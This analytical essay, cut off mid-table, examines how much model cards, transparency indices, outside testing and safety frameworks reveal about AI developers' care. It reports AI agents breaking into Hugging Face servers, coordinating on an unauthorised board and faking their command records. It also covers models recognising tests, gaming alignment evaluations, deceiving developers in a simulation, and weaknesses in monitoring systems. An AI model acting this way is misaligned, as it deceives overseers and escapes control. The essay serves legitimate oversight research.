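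In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of about 32,000 model cards from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models that anyone can download. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers usually filled in the section on training but often skipped the ones on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The team also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads rose somewhat afterwards, so a good card may attract users.

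Nearly all popular models now have a card, so readers can no longer use its presence to identify careful developers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, found them for 993 of the site's top 1,000. The contents vary much more, and only 231 of the 926 English cards in the second study had at least 1,000 words of description.

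Three quarters of the cards in Chae and colleagues' sample had fields about safety. The team counted safety-related keywords to see what these fields covered. The count is a crude measure because a developer can mention a risk without testing for it, and many safety sections contained only general disclaimers. The number of keywords depended mostly on the developer. Meta and Google used many, while Alibaba used few for its Qwen models. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. Developers seem to have house styles, and a developer that reuses its template will produce similar cards for well-tested and poorly tested models.

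Software can now write model cards too. Toma and colleagues gave a language model the files and research papers for 48 popular models and had it write a card for each. Of these cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the typical card among the rest had one inaccurate section. The generated cards differed most from the human-written ones in sections that call for judgment, such as caveats and recommendations. The task may have been easier than usual, because the team chose well-documented models and the language model may have seen some of the original cards in training.

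The software relied heavily on the research papers, so somebody still had to test the model and write up the results. But a developer that generates its card with software may miss the effect that Mitchell and colleagues hoped producing a card would have.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measure of disclosure by AI companies. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.) A team led from Stanford scores each company on 100 indicators, giving one point for each fact the company discloses well enough. The indicators cover everything a company makes public, including its cards, and range from the energy used in training to the results of safety tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which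 appears to be the latest as of December 2026.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by 7 companies, and by the index team for 6 | 41 | 95 |

The team changed its method in both 2024 and 2025, so the rise and fall in the averages don't by themselves show that companies opened up and then closed again. In 2024 the team asked companies to write reports, and the companies used them to publish facts they had never released before, on about 17 indicators each. Much of this information came out because the team had asked for it.

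In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators, keeping only 9 of the 100 unchanged. Many became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically optimised the model for in the later stages of training. The team relaxed others, for example by asking for the five largest sources of a type of data instead of all of them.

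The team also scored different companies. The published scores make it possible to separate the nine companies that appear in both years from the rest:

| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored in both years (9) | about 55 | 49 |
| Scored only in 2024 (5) | low 60s | – |
| Scored for the first time in 2025 (4) | – | 22 |
| All | 58 | 41 |

The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all scored badly. The nine companies that stayed lost only about 6 points on average, so about two thirds of the 17-point drop comes from the change of companies. Seven of the nine fell, most steeply Mistral (from 55 to 18), Meta (60 to 31) and OpenAI (49 to 35). IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

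Even the 6-point fall may partly reflect who wrote the reports. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but in 2025 the index team had to write the first drafts for Mistral and Anthropic. Companies that write their own reports tend to score much higher, partly because they can add facts that outsiders couldn't find. Without those two companies, the average fall is less than 2 points, although five of the remaining seven scores still fell. Leaving them out probably understates the change, because a company that stops cooperating may well have become more secretive.

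Facts that a company once published and now withholds are better evidence of a decline than the averages. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped saying whose computers it trained on. It also explained in its GPT-4 system card how it catches and suspends users who break its rules, but its card for o3, a later model, contains much less on this. Wan and colleagues picked these examples, so the examples don't show how common such losses are. Most of them also concern how companies build and run their models. A careful company has as much reason as a careless one to withhold this information, because companies face copyright lawsuits over training data and don't want to help competitors.

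Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 7 of the 23 companies it contacted (30%) agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 14 of 19 (74%) the year before. The team contacted a wider range of companies in 2025, including Chinese ones, which could explain part of the fall. But all seven companies that agreed had also taken part in 2024, so half of the earlier participants didn't return. Some of those may no longer have been eligible, since the team left out developers that hadn't released a foundation model in 2025.

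A high score also depends on how much work a company puts into the index. Companies could respond to their first scores, and this raised the final scores by almost 10 points on average. In 2025 the team gave companies sample answers, and IBM formatted nearly all of its answers like them. This isn't dishonest, and it made the answers more useful, but it means that scores partly reflect what Frankel and Kartik call gaming ability.

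Readers also learn little from the total about the companies whose models worry people most. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one. Readers might learn more from individual items. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

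### Topics that developers have dropped

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. They scored each report from 0 (nothing) to 3 (detailed results) on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. The average score for environmental costs fell from about 1.6 in 2022 to 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025. The average for bias fell from about 0.9 in 2023 to 0.6 in 2025, although it rose in the last quarter they covered.

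Different developers released models in different years, so comparisons within one company are more convincing. Meta got the top score on bias for three early models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but no more than 1 for any model from Llama 3 onwards. It did get the top score on environmental impact for Llama 4. Google's environmental score fell from 3 for a 2021 model to 0 for Gemini 2.5, while its privacy score rose from 0 to 3.

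Interviews with developers suggest that some of this was deliberate. One said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies had stopped reporting on the environment because they didn't want to look bad. Readers can't tell whether a developer that stops reporting for such reasons is running the same tests as before or none at all.

Reuel and colleagues also compared developers with outside researchers, who scored 2.62 on average against the developers' 0.72. I wouldn't make much of this gap, because the team found most of the outside studies by searching for each topic. A study of bias therefore earned a high score for covering bias, while a developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out.

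The team also did not score tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. A developer that moved staff from work on bias to work on biosecurity would therefore seem to be disclosing less, even if its cards had become longer and its most serious tests had improved.

Developers also disclose little about AI agents, a newer kind of product that browses the web or uses software for its users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), led by Leon Staufer at the University of Cambridge, covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30.

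Many agent developers rely on the card for the underlying model, which may belong to another company. That card can't show customers how the agent behaves once it has passwords and a browser. The index team changed its selection rules after the first edition in 2024, so these figures show a gap in disclosure but aren't evidence of a decline.

### Scoring cards by machine

Reading all these documents takes people weeks, so some researchers use language models instead. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. They then built software that searched the web for a model's documentation and had three language models vote on whether the documentation covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Scoring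 50 models cost less than $3.

Depending on which assessment they read, a reader could call xAI, which makes the Grok models, one of the most open developers or one of the most secretive. The Atlas by Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80% of the possible points, placing it among the best performers. Wan and colleagues at Stanford had earlier given it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. The two teams assessed different Grok models and used different criteria. The Atlas gives 45% of its points for safety tests and critical risks, while about a third of the Stanford indicators concern data, computing power and other inputs.

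The Atlas scores would be more convincing if people had checked the machine's judgments. Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent to search for information. It found a good deal that the human team had missed, but it also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to review its results.

PRISMA and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) both score whether a developer has disclosed something, so a developer can score well by describing a weak test in full. *Evaluation Cards*, which presents a system for collecting test results from many sources, warns that developers could use high completeness scores for "safetywashing" by treating them as proof that the tests were good. If customers began choosing models by such scores, developers would have a reason to add a paragraph on each missing topic.

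### Long cards that are hard to compare

The largest developers write long cards. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards in September 2026 for *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, and the cards total about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. At 250 words a minute, an average system card takes about two hours to read, and the whole collection takes about 32 hours.

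A customer who read all the cards still couldn't tell which model is safest, because developers report few of the same tests. Even when two developers use the same test, they may run different parts of it, or give the model different tools or more time to reason. Campsie and colleagues point out that developers often have good reasons for inventing new tests, since the old ones may miss the risks they care about. But a developer that picks its own tests can also pick ones its model does well on, and readers can't easily tell whether it has.

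Even enthusiasts don't read model cards in full. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of a 319-page Anthropic card, skips some parts and passes quickly over whatever had changed little since the last few cards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* also concentrates on what is new. This is a sensible way to cope with long cards, but a weakness that stays the same from card to card may get less attention each time.

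### One card up close

The 319-page card has also had a more formal review. Anthropic published it on 9 June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable has extra safeguards for general use. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and summarised the results in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

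Simula found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the card's best test results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal software or private methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on settings that customers can't use. When Simula published its summary, outsiders couldn't test the models at all, because Anthropic had shut them down to comply with a US export control order. Simula notes that results are similarly hard to reproduce across the industry.

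The more serious criticism concerns how Anthropic presented bad news. According to Simula, the new model was more likely than earlier ones to undermine safety research, and worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input (prompt injection) and at handling users at risk of self-harm. In a test by the UK's AI safety institute, included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise a safety research task. Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, so it's unclear whether the rise was, say, from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%.

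Simula concluded that Anthropic had disclosed these regressions quietly, under a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that the card made the model look better than the evidence justified. The criticism is about emphasis, since Anthropic did report the regressions.

Simula did find that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training. But Anthropic had stopped reporting some details about contamination that it used to include. A reader who compared its disclosures only with its rivals', or only with its own earlier ones, would get the wrong impression. Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and treats the problem as industry-wide. If Anthropic has replied, its reply isn't easy to find.

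Simula also objected to a hidden safeguard. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release, explains that Fable 5 originally gave weaker answers to people who wanted help building highly capable AI, without telling them. Anthropic had described this in the card. Two days after publication, it revised the card to say that such requests would now go to one of its Opus models, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. The change log doesn't give a reason, but the timing suggests that Anthropic was responding to criticism. In this case, readers could learn something important from the card that they would have had a hard time discovering by using the product.

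### Do admissions make the cards trustworthy?

Anyone who thinks system cards have kept their signal can cite the hidden safeguard as a good example. Anthropic keeps publishing things that make it look bad. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, the company says the model is less well aligned than its recent Opus and Mythos models and refuses too many legitimate requests in one set of cybersecurity tests.

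A developer has to run a test before it can report an embarrassing result from it. A careful developer has already run the tests for its own purposes, so writing them up takes little extra work. A careless one would have to start from scratch, make up the results or leave a gap. Spence thought a signal has to be harder for low-quality senders to produce. Test results still meet that condition when software writes the text, because the tests still need people, computers and time.

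The cards also differ clearly from one another, which is evidence that careless developers haven't learned to copy careful developers' cards perfectly. If they had, all the cards would look much alike.

However, admissions are weaker evidence than they look, because developers choose which faults to admit. If readers start to treat a few admitted faults as a sign of honesty, every developer can admit a few minor ones. Some bad results would also be risky to hide. For example, the UK institute knew what it had found, so Anthropic could have been caught if it had left the result out.

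Admissions of weakness can even mislead a reader who is comparing developers. Suppose one company reports that its new model resists prompt injection less well than its old one, and another doesn't mention prompt injection. The first company looks worse, though the second may not have run the test. Shared tests would solve this, but Campsie and colleagues found few.

A developer that tests more has more to report, so a 300-page card may well reflect more care than a 10-page one. But a longer card also has more places where bad news can go unnoticed, whether or not the developer intends this. Specialists can still find it, as they did with the June card, where Simula found the regressions and other readers noticed the safeguard. A hospital or small business that reads only the summary depends on those specialists, and there are few of them relative to the number of cards now published.

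I think an expert reader can still learn a fair amount about a developer's testing from a system card, but a casual reader learns much less. The expert can look for specific results, check whether a test has disappeared since the last card and see how the developer explains a bad score. The casual reader mostly sees that the card exists, is long and has a calm summary, all of which a careless developer could achieve.

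### Imitation, improvement or less disclosure?

Of the three patterns in the first section, a fall in disclosure has the most support. The fall is clearest for environmental impact, but some companies have also stopped disclosing facts about their data and computers, and half of the earlier participants no longer write reports for the Stanford index. However, xAI went from publishing very little to publishing what Campsie and colleagues call its first extensive model card, for Grok 4.6 in 2026, and the leading developers write a great deal about dangerous capabilities.

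Of 500 popular open models on Hugging Face, 498 have a card, so careful and careless developers must be publishing cards at nearly the same rate, as in the second stage of the earlier example. Imitation explains this very well, but the figure doesn't measure whether the contents of the cards have converged. So far there is little sign that the contents of the largest developers' system cards have.

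The data can't show whether developers have become more careful in general. Longer cards with more safety tests could reflect greater care or only greater skill at writing cards. The studies take nearly all their evidence from what developers publish, so they lack an independent measure of care that could settle the question.

None of these studies compares the quality of a developer's cards with its later safety incidents, and it seems nobody has done so yet. Such a study would need a record of incidents that doesn't depend on the developers' own reports. Otherwise the most candid companies would have both the best cards and the most recorded incidents, and good cards would wrongly appear to predict poor safety.

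## What does it show when a developer says that outsiders tested its model?

Developers choose, run and write up most of the tests in their system cards, so a reader who doubts a developer needs evidence from someone else. A statement that outsiders tested the model may not provide it, because a careless developer can invite outsiders in for a few days, ignore most of what they find and still truthfully say that they tested the model. How much a reader can learn from the statement depends on the terms the testers worked under.

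### The terms that matter

A reader would want to know who chose the testers, who paid them, and how long they had. AI testers can depend on the developer for fees, as ISO auditors depend on the firms they audit, and testers who take no fee may still hope for another invitation. A tester might need only an afternoon to find a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Finding out how a model behaves when it works alone for days takes much longer.

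Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so the version that outsiders tested may not be the one that customers get. Testers also differ in how much access they get. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and testers who can't read it will struggle to tell a mistake from deliberate deception. Testers who can only use the model with its safeguards on can't tell what it would do if someone bypassed those safeguards.

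Readers who know only that outsiders tested a model can easily overestimate what the testers were looking for. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a report on three ways OpenAI's GPT-5 might cause a catastrophe. METR stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment (whether it reliably does what its developers intend) or the risk of misuse.

Finally, a reader needs to know whether the testers could publish freely and what the developer changed because of their work. In Spence's terms, the right to publish is probably the most important factor in making the statement a signal. Letting testers publish everything is riskier for a careless developer than for a careful one, because they are likely to find more problems in its model, whereas a week of testing costs both developers about the same.

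### Four statements

The table applies these questions to four statements. The right-hand column covers only the statement itself, and a long card may give some of the missing details elsewhere.

| Statement | What the developer disclosed | What a reader can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | More than 400 outside testers and experts, who worked more than 9,000 hours | Which versions they had, what they found, whether they could publish |
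| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Paid outside groups chose their own methods and tested an early version of the Pro model, but not the final one | Who the groups were, how many hours they spent, whether they could publish |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Outsiders tested versions with and without harmlessness training, and their input contributed to the launch decision | How long they had, who paid, whether they could publish |
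| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Outsiders took part in jailbreak testing, and OpenAI retested the model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds | Who they were, how long they had, how many jailbreaks they found |

The GPT-5 figures are among the least useful, though they sound the most impressive. They work out at about 22 hours per tester, but a reader can't tell from them how many serious faults the testers found. Any developer with enough money could buy the same number of hours. Google's statement is less flattering but more informative, because readers learn from it that the outside groups never tested the model that went on general sale.

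In the Astra card, OpenAI cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" as part of its evidence that the model resists jailbreaks better than its predecessors, but readers can learn almost nothing about the outsiders from that phrase. The card is more informative about the testers it names, with separate sections on work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and by Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception. According to the contents list, OpenAI gave Apollo's alignment tests less than a page.

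### An outside report in full

A much fuller account of outsiders' work appeared in August 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

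Readers can answer nearly all the questions above from the report. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the raw chains of thought, and interviewed nine researchers. They couldn't run the research model that had led the attack because OpenAI had shut it down. They also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

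OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine and publish. It chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out earlier message boards that agents had used during training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. None covered how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of raw reasoning, though their private report had contained more than 100. The public report marks most of the cuts and states on its first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

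The investigators also describe how they checked whether they had the right data. They had planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and later about 285, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the team back to study a much larger set of transcripts. This time they identified which agent had likely written each message for 99 out of 100 messages.

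The investigators learned only on the extra visit that agents had successfully faked records of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. If the team had stopped after two days, OpenAI could still have truthfully announced that independent researchers had investigated the incident.

In a methodology appendix, the investigators say that AI agents did most of the analysis. For this they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They searched the full set of transcripts 12 times for particular kinds of behaviour, but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from some of those searches. They also had to estimate when each action happened. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

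These admissions let readers judge which findings to trust. The investigators' claim to have nearly all the relevant transcripts rests on a simple check, and OpenAI repeated an earlier version of it. Their account of the agents' motives depends much more on an unreliable AI reader. Outsiders still can't rerun the analysis. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, but acknowledges that the team shared neither its code nor the prompts it gave the AI agents.

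OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI states in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, "to validate key findings". That sentence doesn't specify which findings the advisers checked or whether they disagreed with any. OpenAI adds that the METR and Redwood work informed its analysis. Readers could mistake this for an endorsement, but Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job.

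In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter objected that OpenAI had imposed "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken full credit for having an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, by law if necessary. METR itself had called for a wider inquiry, proposing that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

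Wijk and colleagues defend the exercise as an excellent precedent and praise OpenAI for sharing more data when they asked. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. So refusing a fee didn't make them fully independent, because they still needed developers to give them access. Because they disclosed this pressure, readers can allow for it.

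### Models that recognise a test

Even testers with plenty of time and complete freedom to publish can get results that mean little. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer in a system card than it is in use.

The size of the problem depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a well-aligned model never misbehaves, while a misaligned one misbehaves in 5% of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does. If the misaligned model recognises no tests, its chance of a clean record over 100 tests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The well-aligned model is then about 170 times as likely to have a clean record, so a clean record is very strong evidence that a model is well aligned.

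| Tests recognised, of 100 | Misaligned model's chance of a clean record | How many times likelier a well-aligned model is to have one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 170 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 74 |
| 43 | 5% | 19 |
| 90 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100% | 1 |

The second and third rows use real figures. According to Forkast, Apollo found that 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol included a statement that the model was in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. If models recognised tests at random, we could still learn a good deal from clean results at either rate.

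But models probably don't recognise tests at random. A good test for misbehaviour tempts the model, and an obvious temptation makes the test easy to spot. Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*, a page with an AI-written summary, cites research by Igor Ivanov in which models detected tests for scheming with a probability of 90% to 98%. Rewriting the tests lowered this only to between 80% and 90%. In the example, cutting the recognised tests from 90 to 80 would raise the last column only from 1.7 to 2.8.

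The published rates also count only what the model writes down. Sol's lower rate could mean that it recognised fewer tests than GPT-5.5 or that it mentioned them less often. The distinction matters even more for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI found better than Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised it to stress that its measure of "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it, covers only reasoning the model puts into words. OpenAI also added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

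Apollo has twice declined to treat a good test result as reassuring. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it found no extreme misalignment, but the model often said it was being tested. In a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo said it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments". Apollo reached a similar conclusion about Astra, which voiced much more awareness of being tested than Sol did. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way.

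These refusals make Apollo a more credible tester, since both developers would presumably have preferred a pass. But a reader who learned only that Apollo had tested the model and found nothing extreme would be reassured, even though Apollo thought its tests had settled very little.

Bad results are harder to dismiss, because a model that mistakes a real environment for a test can do real damage. AISI put Astra in a simulation modelled on the summer's incidents, and the model wrote malicious code and invented identities to deceive software developers. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might have behaved better in a real one. However, AISI pointed out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

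Testers can also try to make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test software that produces transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. The study still lists evaluation awareness and the narrow range of scenarios among its limitations. But checking whether models can tell the difference gives readers some idea how much to trust a clean result.

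### Training to the test

A test can also lose signal because of how the developer trains the model, even if the developer doesn't cheat. After an embarrassing incident, a careful developer will want to train its next model not to repeat it, and to test whether the training worked. If the training and the test are too alike, the model may learn only to avoid one kind of bad behaviour in one kind of situation, and it will pass the test whether or not it has learned anything more general.

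OpenAI's main evidence for Astra's alignment raises this problem. OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face incident to build a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the public product's safeguards, and that Astra never did.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the incident's three investigators, wasn't reassured by the fall from a high rate to nearly zero. Transformer quotes him as saying that it looked like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI suppressing specific faults while leaving their cause in place. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same argument from another OpenAI test, which replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but the post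 points out that flags at severity levels 1 and 2, apparently the milder ones, were almost as common as before. If Astra's underlying motives had improved, these should have fallen too.

This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a real cure would also bring the score on OpenAI's test down to zero. A test that the developer didn't design would better show whether the cure was real. AISI's simulation came close to this, and according to the LessWrong post, Astra took malicious actions in up to 12% of runs when it was unclear whether the task allowed internet access. The two tests used different tasks, so the 0% and 12% aren't directly comparable. But AISI's result shows that Astra still exceeded its instructions in some situations, although a reader could easily have concluded from OpenAI's result that it had stopped.

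Developers can guard against this problem in their own tests by holding some material back from training. OpenAI did this for jailbreaks. It used AI models to write the attacks, and half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker whose prompts it hadn't used in training. Its prompt injection tests are less reassuring because OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra and to measure the result. The share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI also had the security company Gray Swan run a separate test, and a good score there would be stronger evidence because someone else wrote the attacks. That advantage would fade if OpenAI began training on attacks like Gray Swan's.

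Training to the test can also combine with evaluation awareness. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo tried a training method meant to stop models from secretly pursuing their own goals. AINews' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports that the method reduced covert actions by up to 30 times, but that the researchers warned models might behave differently when they noticed a test. So some of the improvement could have come from models getting better at spotting tests. Cotra thinks this problem is widespread, and writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the published alignment tests.

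In Frankel and Kartik's model, a producer chooses to game a document, and does so less when readers discount it. Training to the test is different because a sincere developer may not know that it is inflating its scores, and would then have no reason to stop when readers became more sceptical.

### Is red-teaming just for show?

Before any of these models existed, Michael Feffer and colleagues reviewed how AI companies and researchers used red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024) found that the exercises differed widely in purpose, in what they tested and in what developers did with the results. It concluded that red-teaming could be useful, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", a display that makes people feel safer without making them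 safer.

This criticism still applies to the GPT-5 figures, because a developer could publish a count of testers and hours even if the testing found no problems and led to no changes.

The best reply is that outsiders keep finding problems. AISI's tests found serious ones in both Mythos 5 and Astra, and OpenAI's headline test had missed those in Astra. A METR researcher found several new weaknesses in three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems (METR, 2026). Anthropic has since fixed some of them, though METR judged that none seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, October 2026) describes faults found during three weeks with deep access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR hadn't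 checked this, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Outsiders can also combine evidence from several companies. Participating developers shared models and internal information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR combined these with its own tests and the companies' system cards to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do so. A system card for one model can't show whether such a risk is common across the industry.

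The critics and the defenders are partly answering different questions, namely whether outside testing improves the model and what readers can learn from the developer's statement about it. If outsiders find faults and the developer fixes them, testing improves the model even when the public statement is a single vague sentence. But readers who see only that sentence can't distinguish this developer from one that ignored its testers.

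The list of successes is also selective. It comes mostly from developers that gave outsiders substantial access and let them publish, and these developers may be more careful than others. If a developer refuses access or keeps the testers' findings to itself, no failure appears in the public record. Nobody outside the companies knows how often outside testing leads to no change.

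## Do frontier safety frameworks bind the companies that publish them?

System cards and testers' reports describe completed work, while a frontier safety framework sets out what a developer promises to do later, when its most dangerous model may also be its most valuable. Any company can easily publish a promise, so by Spence's reasoning outsiders learn little from the text alone. They learn more when the promise falls due and keeping it requires a sacrifice, such as weeks of delay, because a careful company should be more willing to make it than a careless one. Several of these promises fell due in 2026.

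### How a framework works

A framework sets a capability threshold, a way to test whether a model has reached it, the safeguards the company must then have, and who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic training to create a known biological threat. OpenAI starts with automated tests, with warning scores chosen in advance, and can follow up with slower work by human experts. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, using "holistic judgment" as well as the scores.

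OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model rated High, and even during development for a model rated Critical. A model is rated Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

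Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as current on 2 December. The policy's most precise threshold concerns automated AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for much of a doubling in the pace of progress and the trend seems likely to speed up further. If a year's progress without AI's help were equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, a year's progress at double the pace would be equivalent to using 81 times as much (9 × 9). Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's safety case is adequate. If the case depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors, must also approve it.

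Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also starts from capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest revision as an improvement, but it criticizes the new governance section as thin and notes that the framework still depends on the company's own judgment.

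Each of the three companies therefore judges itself, and the wording leaves it plenty of discretion. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as better than the old one but criticizes it for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Without that standard, the commentary argues, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### How the promises have changed

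Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023 and has issued eight revisions, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its own since May 2024. OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025. The table compares some of the earlier promises with the current ones.

| Company and subject | Earlier promise | Present wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
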